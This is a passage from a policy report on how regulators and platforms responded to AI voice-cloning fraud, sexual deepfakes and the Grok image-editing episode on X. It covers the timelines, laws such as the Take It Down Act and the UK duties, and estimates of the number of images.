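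The regulator in the table is the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees telephone companies. Its ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), took 18 days because the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already prohibited most calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the prior consent of the person called. Congress had never defined "artificial." The FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words. It issued this interpretation as a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of what existing law means, which took effect on release.

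Much of the work for the FCC's vote was also done before the calls. On November 16, 2023, the agency had opened an inquiry into AI in telephone calls and written that voice cloning appeared to fall under the 1991 Act. Five days before the calls, 26 state attorneys general endorsed that reading. USTelecom, a trade group of phone companies, had asked for the same clarification, and no commenter opposed it. In 2023, a federal appeals court had also described artificial voices as including those that come from AI. The Commission already had its legal argument and public comments when the scandal gave it a reason to vote. The vote came 12 weeks after the inquiry opened and more than a year after the 4chan clips.

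Like the Act itself, the ruling applies only to people who place calls, so it gives makers of voice tools no new duty and does not cover cloned voices in advertisements or video meetings. Posing as a kidnapped grandchild to extort money was already illegal, so for those callers the ruling mainly changes who can bring a case and how much it can cost them. According to Fortune, the maximum fine is more than $23,000 per call. People who receive such calls can sue for up to $1,500 per call, and state attorneys general can also use the Act against voice-cloning scams.

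Neither penalty in the New Hampshire case came from the 1991 Act, as the telecommunications lawyer Yaron Dori (2024) pointed out. The FCC fined Kramer for using Sullivan's number under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids displaying a false number to defraud or cause harm. That law would have applied equally if he had hired a human impressionist.

Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls on the network, paid a settlement over its failure to verify them properly. US phone companies must use a system called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the originating carrier digitally attests that the caller is entitled to use the number displayed. CyberScoop reported that the FCC told Lingo in February and again in May that it had failed to apply the system properly. Lingo replied that it had no part in producing the calls and had followed all federal rules. The FCC sought $2 million, and WBUR (2024) reported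 a settlement of $1 million. Lingo also had to hire a senior manager who knew the system and check its customers more thoroughly. According to Dori, the FCC had never before enforced these authentication rules, so the scandal led to at least one enforcement of a duty that already existed.

In the state prosecution, a New Hampshire jury found Kramer not guilty on every count of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had admitted arranging the calls, so the dispute was over whether they amounted to those crimes.

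### Families, firms and the size of the losses

Criminals posed as relatives in trouble long before they could clone a voice. In a statement attached to the ruling, FCC commissioner Geoffrey Starks described parents who had heard what sounded like their own child claiming to have been kidnapped. Rahul Sood, Pindrop's chief product officer, told Axios (*AI voice-cloning scams*, 2025) that the pace of such calls and the believability of the voice had "fundamentally changed," though his company profits if people believe this.

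The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, warned families about cloned voices in March 2023, less than two months after the 4chan clips. The FBI issued a broader alert about generative AI in financial fraud in December 2024 and advised families to agree on a secret word. With such an alert, a government acknowledges the fraud but shifts the work of stopping it to the person who answers the phone.

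Fraudsters also use cloned voices and faces against firms, for larger sums. In early 2024 Hong Kong police disclosed that an employee of a multinational, later identified as the engineering company Arup, had joined a video meeting in which the chief financial officer and all the other participants were fake. The employee then transferred about $25 million. Because the employee was authorized to order the transfers, a bank's check on the customer's identity would have found nothing wrong.

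Some banks let customers identify themselves by voice, and the security firm Recorded Future warned in 2023 that cloned voices could defeat such checks. Banks are better placed to stop this kind of fraud than they were in the Arup case, because the fraudster uses the fake voice on the bank directly. A bank can stop accepting voice as proof of identity without waiting for the tool maker or the carrier.

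Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to imposter scams in 2024, according to the FTC. That total covers anyone who posed as a relative, an official or a company, with or without AI. In its internet crime report for 2025, the FBI counted about 22,000 complaints involving AI, with losses of roughly $890 million, about 4% of the almost $21 billion lost in all reported internet crime. The FBI's AI figure also includes investment fraud and other schemes that need not involve impersonation, so dividing it by the FTC's total would not give the AI share of imposter scams.

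Even the FBI's narrower number depends on what victims noticed. A victim who never suspects that the voice was synthetic will report an ordinary scam, and another may mistake a skilled human mimic for AI. Many victims report nothing. The figures can show that AI-enabled fraud is large, but not when it began or whether a safeguard at one voice company reduced it.

### Advertisements with borrowed faces

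In the same ruling of February 2024, FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel mentioned "Tom Hanks hawking dental plans online." The actor had warned his followers about that AI-generated video in October 2023. Fake endorsements were already an old problem, and the British consumer adviser Martin Lewis had sued Facebook in 2018 over scam advertisements that used his name and photograph. Generative AI let fraudsters add a moving face and a voice.

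Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced a test of facial recognition against scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces in October 2024. When its systems flag a possible scam, they compare the face in the advertisement with the celebrity's profile pictures, and Meta blocks the advertisement if the face matches and the offer is fraudulent. The announcement came about a year after Hanks's warning and more than six years after Lewis's lawsuit. The method protects people whose faces Meta has enrolled, so it does little for a local doctor or a dead actor.

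Meta also has less reason to hurry than ElevenLabs had. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. According to the documents, the company banned an advertiser only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged higher prices to suspicious advertisers below that threshold. Meta called the 10% estimate rough and overly inclusive. A high threshold protects honest advertisers from wrongful bans, the concern that led Stack Overflow's owner to distrust detectors, but Meta also collects money from the doubtful cases.

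US law has mostly targeted the impersonator. The FTC began work on its impersonation rule in December 2021, before any of the tools in these cases existed, and the *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) took effect on April 1, 2024. The FTC spent the 27 months on two rounds of public comment and a hearing, steps the FCC could largely skip because it was interpreting an existing law, while the FTC was writing a new rule. The rule forbids posing as a government, a business or their officials and agents. It doesn't cover an advertisement with a deepfake of Tom Hanks unless the advertisement also impersonates a company.

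The FTC tried to close that gap at once. Alongside the final rule it issued *Proposed Amendments to Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, which would ban impersonating individuals and extend liability beyond the impostor. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI*, explained that the wider liability could reach an AI company or payment processor that knowingly let a scammer use its service, but that nobody could predict how the FTC would decide that a company had "reason to know." The agency held a hearing in January 2025. In the autumn of 2026 the rule still had its old title and scope, so the proposed ban on impersonating individuals remained unresolved after more than two and a half years.

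On September 24, 2026, the FTC announced that it was seeking comment on the platforms' part in these scams. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the agency as writing that impersonation schemes "have been amplified" by platforms that profit from optimizing advertisements for anyone, legitimate or not. To optimize an advertisement, the platform's software picks out the users most likely to respond, so it may find victims for a scammer. The FTC asked whether search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces should face rules, but it did not propose the text of any rule. Chris Mufarrige, who heads its consumer protection bureau, had said of technology platforms in an interview with the Atlanta station WSB-TV, "we just don't think that they're doing enough."

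The consumer group Truth in Advertising filed a comment in favor of such rules on November 30. Its evidence, in *Platforms That Profit from Imposter Scams Should Answer for Them*, involves no AI. When its staff searched Google for "passport application," the first sponsored result was a private company called Gov+, above the State Department's own site. Google's written policy is to label such advertisements "Not a government website," and it had labeled some of them but not this one. If Google can't reliably label passport services, which it can check against a list of certified providers, it will probably have more trouble catching a convincing fake of a celebrity.

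The FTC's October 1 notice begins the procedure that took 27 months last time. On the same schedule, a rule for platforms would take effect around January 2029, more than five years after Hanks's warning.

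## Case records: sexual deepfakes from 2017 to the removal laws of 2026

Sexual deepfakes were spreading five years before ChatGPT, so they have the longest record of any abuse wave. They are a form of non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual images of a real person, whether authentic or generated, made or shared without that person's consent.

### Reddit and the bans of early 2018

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which the performers' faces had been replaced with those of famous actresses. For each swap, a neural network trained on pictures of an actress and a performer learned to compress either woman's face into a short description of its pose, expression and lighting. A separate network for each woman learned to turn that description back into her face. The user then compressed a frame of the performer and gave the result to the actress's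 network, which drew the actress with the performer's expression.

Vice's technology site Motherboard documented the videos on December 11, 2017, which this report uses as the onset date. In January 2018 another user released FakeApp, which packaged the method for people who could not program, and Reddit's deepfakes forum grew to about 90,000 subscribers. Between late January and early February, the chat service Discord, the clip host Gfycat, Twitter, Pornhub and Reddit all announced bans. Reddit closed the forum on February 7 and that day rewrote its rule on involuntary pornography to cover faked images. Its first restriction and its written rule both came about eight weeks after onset.

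Other sites enforced their bans less thoroughly. In April 2018 BuzzFeed News easily found more than 70 deepfake videos on Pornhub. MrDeepFakes, a site devoted to these videos, opened within weeks of Reddit's ban and gave Reddit's former users a new place to go. Reddit could delete a forum, but it could not control the copies of FakeApp on its members' computers or another site's server.

### DeepNude and its successors

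FakeApp needed many pictures of the victim and hours of computing. DeepNude, a $50 program released in June 2019, needed one photograph of a clothed woman and produced a fake nude in under a minute. Motherboard covered it on June 26, and the developer withdrew the program the next day.

Few abusive tools have been withdrawn from sale as quickly as DeepNude, but the withdrawal had little effect. The program ran on the buyer's own computer, so existing copies kept working and its developer, unlike ElevenLabs, could not control how people used them. Within two weeks the code-hosting site GitHub was removing versions that other people had uploaded. A year later the security company Sensity found a bot on the messaging app Telegram that used a version of the software. By the end of July 2020, users had publicly shared the bot's fake nudes of more than 100,000 women.

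Image generators made later tools better and easier to run as websites. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, counted 24 million visitors to 34 "nudification" services in September 2023. That year, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used one to make fake nudes of their female schoolmates. MediaLaws' *Deepfake cyberbullying, social media platform policies, and regulatory responses* describes the case as one of the first in which minors bullied their peers this way.

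### Taylor Swift on X

On January 24, 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift began to spread on X (formerly Twitter). One post received about 45 million views in the roughly 17 hours before X suspended the account that posted it. On January 27, X blocked searches for her name, which an executive described as a temporary action. It lifted the block two days later.

X had adopted a written rule against sexual deepfakes in February 2018, when it was still called Twitter. Six years later, it could not apply the rule quickly for one of the most famous people in the world, and had to use a search block that also hid every ordinary post about her from search. A search block is also of little use to a victim whom nobody is searching for by name. Microsoft tightened its image generator after the news site 404 Media traced some of the pictures to a Telegram group whose members were using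 it. Microsoft and X each acted within about a week.

### Stores, advertisements and a lost supplier

Nudification services usually rely on other companies. They may need an app store for distribution, advertising to find customers, a hosting company, a login system and a payment processor, and each of these suppliers can restrict the service. In July 2025, Wired reported on an analysis of 85 nudification websites, of which 62 used hosting or content delivery from Amazon or Cloudflare and 54 accepted Google's sign-in system.

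The suppliers were slow to use this power. MediaLaws dates wide public access to nudification tools from 2019 and notes that they remained available even in app stores until recently. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, still found 55 of these apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, and both companies then removed some. The researcher Alexios Mantzarlis counted more than 8,000 advertisements for a single service, Crush AI, on Meta's platforms in the first two weeks of 2025, although Meta's rules forbade them. Meta sued the maker that June, six years after DeepNude appeared. Apple, Google and Meta are easy to find and regulate, unlike the anonymous operators of these services. They also took a share of the sales or were paid for the advertisements.

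The closure of MrDeepFakes shows how much one supplier can matter. In a 2025 paper, Catherine Han and colleagues counted about 43,000 sexual deepfake videos on the site, depicting some 3,800 people and viewed more than 1.5 billion times. In early May 2025 a notice replaced the whole site. It read, "A critical service provider has terminated service permanently," and added that a loss of data made it impossible to continue.

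The notice did not name the provider or give its reason, and the operators had other reasons to quit. Journalists in several countries were about to publish the identity of a man they linked to the site, and the US House of Representatives had just passed a bill against sexual deepfakes by 409 votes to 2. But if the notice is accurate, one company's decision shut down the site, which seven years of bans on other platforms had not done. Most suppliers can be replaced, since a service that loses its advertising account can open another. The archive of videos was harder to replace, so the lost data probably mattered more than the lost contract.

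### The Take It Down Act

Republican senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the Take It Down Act on June 18, 2024, and often cited a Texas teenager whose fake nudes had stayed on Snapchat for almost nine months. President Donald Trump signed the bill on May 19, 2025. According to IAPP's *Take It Down Act* (2026), the law's ban on knowingly publishing nonconsensual intimate images, real or synthetic, took effect immediately, adding to existing deepfake crimes in almost every state. Platforms had another year to prepare for their duties under the law.

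Since May 19, 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove a nonconsensual intimate image, along with any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. According to the National Law Review, a request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement that the requester believes in good faith that it was not consensual, and contact details. The law covers services that serve the public and mainly carry users' content, and those that regularly publish such images. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) puts the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

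The FTC's first step was to send letters reminding large platforms of the deadline, beginning on May 11, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC (2026) listed 15 recipients, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok and X. On the day the duty began, it opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, for complaints about platforms that ignore a valid request or offer no way to make one. The Record's *FTC warns 12 major tech firms of violating Take It Down Act* (2026) reports that the agency also advised companies to number each request so that victims can track it, and to share digital fingerprints of the images with one another. The article's headline is wrong, because the 12 firms that received warnings on May 20 were nudification companies, according to the FTC's (2026) announcement.

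The FTC accused those 12 of offering victims no way to request removal. In its letter of May 20, 2026, the agency stressed that it had made no formal finding of a violation and asked for a reply within 48 hours. The legal basis is awkward because the Act regulates the publication of images and does not ban the tools that make them. A nudification company could apparently meet this demand by adding a removal request form and honoring the requests. A company that shows each fake only to the customer who ordered it might also argue that it publishes nothing.

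In September the FTC published another alert, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), for people whose images are still up 48 hours after they asked for removal. The agency has not yet announced any fines against platforms under the Act.

Prosecutors have gone further under the criminal provisions. NCOSE, a campaign group that lobbied for the law, reports the first conviction in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026). The man convicted in April 2026 had installed more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and harassed his victims by phone and online. Orrick also reports two arrests in New York.

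In June the government seized the domain names CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had carried hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes. *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey, describes this as the first such seizure under the Act. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared evidence with France, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. Domain names are another control point, because American courts can reach a .com address even if the operator lives abroad. A seizure doesn't delete the files, but the arrest makes it less likely that the same site will reappear under a new name.

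Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes checks of 16 platforms between May 12 and 19, 2026. By the law's deadline, the reporters had found a way to report a deepfake nude on every platform except Apple's App Store. Some routes were hard to use. Bluesky, for example, required an account, so a victim would apparently have to join the network to report an image. The checks did not test whether companies acted on reports. X had failed to do so when researchers tested it in 2024.

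### Objections to the Act and the replies

Critics of the Act mostly share its aim but expect platforms to delete too much. A platform that leaves up an unlawful image past the 48-hour deadline risks a large penalty, while the law protects it from liability for deleting lawful images in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the result is "shoot first, ask questions never." She worries about false reports against trans people, sex workers who publish their own pictures, and political speech that the administration dislikes.

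American copyright law has required quick removal on request for more than 25 years, but it lets the uploader file a counter-notice to have the material restored and makes people liable for knowingly false claims. The Take It Down Act has neither safeguard. Supporters can reply that a counter-notice would put the picture back online while the parties argued, and that wrongly deleting a nude usually does less damage than leaving up a nonconsensual one, real or fake. The signed request also gives some protection against abuse, but it is weak because the platform has two days to judge a statement it usually cannot check.

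The reply is strongest in the typical case, where a private person appears in a sexual picture that she did not publish. It is weaker for satire, journalism and commercial pornography, where a false report can silence people or cost them their income. The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how many removals they reverse, so the figures needed to settle the dispute may not become available.

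Other critics worry about private messages. The FTC says the Act covers messaging services, and digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued before it passed that a company cannot search encrypted chats for copies without weakening the encryption. The Act requires only reasonable efforts to find identical copies that the platform knows of, and Orrick notes that nobody yet knows what "reasonable efforts" means. Companies therefore can't be sure that an encrypted service is safe from enforcement. Much of the abuse happens in private groups that victims cannot see.

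Pfefferkorn also expects uneven enforcement, with platforms close to the administration, X in particular, facing few consequences. Trump gave critics some reason for suspicion when he told Congress in 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too." The FTC included X among the 15 companies it reminded, but a reminder carries no penalty. The agency's choice of its first enforcement target will be better evidence of whether it treats platforms evenly.

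Some victims' advocates think the law is too lenient. NCOSE is campaigning for a companion bill, the DEFIANCE Act, that would let victims sue the people responsible. IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn* quotes Hanna Basha, a lawyer who has represented a victim in Britain, questioning the same time limit in the British version of the duty: "Why 48 hours and not 24 or even 12?" A shorter limit would help victims but leave less time to detect false reports, which would worsen the problem Pfefferkorn raises.

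Banning the tools raises a different free-speech question. Minnesota has passed such a ban, and xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026), a technology commentator with no sympathy for the company, argued that the ban is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional.

### The British duties

Britain regulates platforms' systems as well as their handling of individual requests. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, services must take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering certain illegal content, including non-consensual intimate images, and must remove such content quickly once they know about it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and publishes codes describing what it expects of services. Its first codes on illegal content date from early 2025.

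Ofcom proposed a measure on intimate images in June 2025, later brought its decision forward, and announced it in *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) on May 18, 2026. The measure, which came into force on September 30, recommends "hash matching," in which software turns a picture into a digital fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with a database of hashes of known abusive pictures. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, because changing a single pixel changes the hash completely. A perceptual hash changes little when somebody crops or compresses the picture, so it can find altered versions but sometimes flags innocent pictures.

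Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) recommend hash matching for pornography sites, file-sharing services and services with more than 700,000 monthly British users if they are at high risk of this abuse. Large services are also covered at medium risk. Services should check the pictures and videos they already host within a reasonable time, and new uploads before users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards. They should generally use perceptual hashing, with cryptographic hashing as a fallback for video.

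Ofcom recommends StopNCII, a database to which victims submit hashes created on their own devices, so the picture itself never leaves their possession. Because nobody has confirmed what the picture shows, a service must review the first content that matches an unverified hash. It may then remove further matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the technology. Services must also review the balance between missed images and false alarms at least every six months. The American law has no safeguards this detailed.

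Hash matching finds only images whose hashes are already in a database, so it misses a new deepfake of the same woman. It can stop old images from returning, which many victims fear, but it cannot stop someone with a nudification tool from making new ones each day. The measure is only a recommendation, although a service that uses another method must be able to show that it works, according to SWGfL's *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse* (2026).

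Ofcom began its enforcement program on September 9, three weeks before the measure took effect, and concentrated on adult sites and messaging services. By late October, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), it had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult services it declined to name. Several of the 25 were installing StopNCII's system. Others had blocked visitors from Britain, as MrDeepFakes did in 2024 when the government announced plans to criminalize making sexual deepfakes. Blocking protects British viewers and may keep the pictures from a British victim's colleagues, but people elsewhere can still see them.

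Britain also passed a 48-hour removal duty in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The UK government says it covers content that is the same as the reported image or "substantially the same," which is broader than the American law's "known identical copies." Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) adds that search engines must comply too, and that ignoring an Ofcom order to remove intimate images can be a crime. The act also makes it an offence for individuals or companies to make or supply a nudification tool. The European Union is adding a similar ban to its AI Act.

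The British Act became law on April 29, 2026, but *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 255* lets ministers decide when most provisions take effect. Only some took effect on June 29, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Ofcom's October update relies entirely on the older duties, so the 48-hour rule was probably not in force by then.

### The lag to each legal duty

Intervals in the table are rounded to the nearest month and measured from two onset dates: Motherboard's first report on face-swapped pornography (December 11, 2017) and its report on DeepNude (June 26, 2019).

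| Duty | In force | From first deepfake report | From DeepNude report |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: platforms must act against illegal intimate images | March 17, 2025 | 7 years 3 months | 5 years 9 months |
| US: crime to publish sexual deepfakes | May 19, 2025 | 7 years 5 months | 5 years 11 months |
| UK: crime to create or request them | February 6, 2026 | 8 years 2 months | 6 years 7 months |
| US: platforms must remove within 48 hours | May 19, 2026 | 8 years 5 months | 6 years 11 months |
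| UK: hash matching in Ofcom's code | September 30, 2026 | 8 years 10 months | 7 years 3 months |

The February 2026 date comes from *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. Some narrower laws came much sooner. Virginia extended its law on intimate images to faked ones on July 1, 2019, less than 19 months after the first report, but the law applied to people who shared the images and imposed no duty on platforms.

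Counting from the Swift images of January 2024 makes the American lag look far shorter, at 16 months to the signing and 28 months to the removal duty. The abuse had been public for six years by then, so that date is the wrong starting point for judging how quickly lawmakers noticed it. It may be a better one for judging how fast Congress can act once a victim is famous, although the Texas case that Cruz cited came before the Swift images.

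The American removal duty took effect eight years and five months after the first report. Cruz introduced the bill six and a half years after that report, its passage and signing took another 11 months, and the law then gave platforms 12 months to prepare. Eight years earlier, Reddit had written and applied its own rule in eight weeks.

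## Case record: Grok image editing on X

In most of the earlier cases, including the Taylor Swift deepfakes on X, one company made the tool and another spread the results. By the end of 2025, X had its own generator, the chatbot Grok, made by X's owner, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company xAI. Users can mention Grok's account in a post, and it replies publicly, sometimes with an image. On December 24, 2025, Musk announced a feature that let users have Grok edit images already on X without the consent of the people who had posted them.

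### Three weeks from launch to block

The table combines the running timeline in Harrison Dupré's *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (2026), written for the news site Futurism, with dates from *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European research group AI Forensics.

| Date | X and xAI | Governments | Days from launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 24 | Musk announces image editing | – | 0 |
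| December 28–31 | Requests to undress women multiply | – | 4–7 |
| January 2 | Musk reacts with a laughing emoji | India gives X 72 hours to report on its countermeasures; French prosecutors promise an investigation | 9 |
| January 3 | Musk warns users against making illegal content | Malaysia announces an investigation | 10 |
| January 5 | – | Ofcom contacts X and xAI; a European Commission spokesperson calls the content illegal | 12 |
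| January 8 | – | Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok | 15 |
| January 9 | X limits image editing to paying users | – | 16 |
| January 11 | – | Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok | 18 |
| January 12 | – | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | 19 |
| January 14 | X stops the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing | California opens an investigation | 21 |

Other accounts differ by a day on a few entries, perhaps because of time zones. They also differ on whether Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok or X itself. Harrison Dupré writes that both countries blocked X, which would have hurt the company much more than losing Grok there.

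Some of the abuse came before the editing feature. Users had been asking Grok to put women in bikinis throughout December, and by December 20–22 some had found that they could then have it make the clothes transparent. If the onset is dated to December 28, X took 12 days to impose a first restriction and 17 to block the account. The volume of images rose most steeply after December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from the account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million from December 31 to January 8.

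The Grok account posted an apology for a sexualized picture of two young girls that it had made on December 28. The apology could be mistaken for the company's acknowledgement, but a user had prompted the chatbot to write it, and xAI itself stayed silent for days, as Ars Technica reported in *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026). The first substantive response was Musk's warning on January 3 that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. This put the blame on users and left the feature unchanged. X did not need a new written rule, because it had forbidden sexual deepfakes since 2018.

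The January 9 limit restricted who could edit images but not the kinds of edits they could make. AI Forensics found that verified users, X's paying customers, had made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. The limit therefore excluded the users who had made most of the images, but subscribers could still edit photos to undress strangers.

On January 14, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis" anywhere in the world. It also promised to refuse requests for such pictures in places where they are illegal. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half at the turn of the year to below 10% by January 13–14. This is outside evidence that enforcement on X had begun to work within about 17 days of onset. But a week later, Conger and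 colleagues found that the account, while largely ignoring requests for bikinis, still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

### The app and the website

Neither restriction covered Grok's own app and website. On January 7, Wired and AI Forensics reported that people were using the website to make pictures and videos far more explicit than those on X. When X began charging for edits two days later, they were still free on the website. On January 15, the day after the block, Harrison Dupré noted reports by Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge that the app and website were still producing photorealistic nudes of real people, including in Britain. AI Forensics could still get sexualized images of individuals from Grok on January 20.

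The restrictions mainly stopped the abuse that outsiders could see. Researchers could count the pictures on X because the Grok account posted them publicly, but pictures made in the app stay private unless the user shares them. After January 14, nobody outside xAI could tell whether people had stopped making these pictures or had moved to the app.

### Counting the images

The most quoted figure, 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced between December 29 and January 8 and classified them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH found 12,995 of them, or 65%, to be sexualized. CCDH applied that share to an estimated total of 4.6 million images. The sample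 also included 101 sexualized images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000 by the same method.

In a random sample of this size, the sampling error on the 65% is less than one percentage point. The figure for children is less certain because 101 cases are compatible with roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images, and that range doesn't account for mistakes in judging age.

CCDH's figure of 3 million is an estimate of sexualized images, and the number of nonconsensual ones is unknown. CCDH counted a picture as sexualized if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, so a beach photograph could qualify. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the original photographs or the prompts, or determined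 whether anyone had consented. Its count would therefore include both a model's edit of her own swimwear picture and a stranger's edit that undressed a woman.

The New York Times calculated its lower figure, at least 1.8 million, from 525,000 images that Grok posted from January 1 to 7. One AI model picked out the images containing women, a second judged whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. At least 41% met both criteria. The Times applied that share to the 4.4 million images posted from December 31 to January 8, a total based on data from Tweet Binder, which collects posts on X. The Times figure leaves out men, which explains part of the gap with CCDH's, but it has the same weakness about consent.

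AI Forensics' earlier sample contained 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1, collected without filtering for content. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people were women. Women in minimal attire therefore appeared in about 43% of the images, close to the Times's 41%. The agreement matters because CCDH is an opponent of Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case.

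*Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (The Star, 2026) reports an analysis by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh covering 24 hours on January 5 and 6. She found that the Grok account posted about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, while the other top five websites for such content averaged 79. Her figure amounts to about 160,000 images a day, somewhat below the Times's average of 200,000. The comparison with other sites is uneven because many of Grok's images were suggestive rather than nude.

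In AI Forensics' data, 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to somebody else's post. An altered picture could therefore appear directly under the victim's own photograph, where her friends and followers could see it. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on January 15.

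### Publicity, cost or governments

Publicity alone does not explain when X acted. The press was covering the images by January 2, but X left the feature unchanged for another week. X may even have benefited from the attention. On January 6 its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. Le Monde reported in March 2026 that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value, but they have not proved it. Publicity probably influenced X through regulators, since Ofcom cited "widespread reports" when it opened its case.

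Cost fits the first restriction better. Making half a million pictures a day for free uses a lot of computing power, and a paywall reduces that use while selling subscriptions. But a company worried mainly about its computing bill would probably have acted when the volume jumped on December 31, not nine days later. Cost also cannot explain the January 14 block, which removed a feature from paying customers.

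Government pressure is the most likely reason for the block. In the five days between the paywall and the block, two countries cut off access and Ofcom opened a case that could end in a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. X's location-based refusals also depended on whether local law forbade the images. California's investigation probably came too late to matter, since the share of revealing images had already fallen when the state announced it. Pressure did not work immediately, as India's 72-hour deadline passed on January 5 with no change to the feature.

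The events in January happened within a few days of each other, so their order cannot settle the question. Minnesota is a cleaner comparison. The state banned nudification tools from August 1, 2026, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, and xAI disabled the capability for users there. Ticong (2026) notes in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that xAI's policy already forbade nudifying real people. Publicity and computing costs were the same in neighboring Wisconsin, so the new law is the obvious explanation for the difference.

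xAI, which was suing Minnesota and had a reason to stress the burden, reported only a little over 10% more moderation of image-editing prompts from the state. Either its existing filters were already catching most requests, or few users were making them. In a small outside test in August, reported in FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law*, Grok refused the station's attempt, while some other apps still made explicit images.

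### One owner for the model and the site

X and xAI could stop the images on their own because they controlled the server that ran the model, the account that posted the images and the site that stored them. They did not need an AI detector, which had failed for Stack Overflow's owner, because every image the Grok account posted was AI-made and appeared next to the user's request. They could stop new images at once by changing a server setting, as a later change that applied only to Minnesota confirmed. ElevenLabs, which had similar control over its voice tool, announced restrictions three days after the abuse began.

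Common ownership also meant that neither Grok's developer nor X had an independent partner that might have objected. A separate developer would have risked its reputation by letting X spread the tool's images, and a separate platform could have cut off a developer that refused to add filters. Instead, the same group gained the traffic and the subscriptions, and its owner was promoting the feature. AI Forensics argues that common ownership gives regulators strong grounds to hold the developer and the platform jointly responsible.

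xAI also seems to have had few people to act on a warning. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. She sets that against an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Outside scrutiny was difficult too. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh, who heads technology research at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, says that X blocked his organization's research into the problem.

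Platforms are also used to dealing with other people's material after somebody complains, but an image generator has to block a request before the picture exists. AI Forensics stressed that plain requests worked, so users did not have to trick Grok. Musk's warning applied the rules for uploads to pictures his own company's software had made.

### The regulators since January

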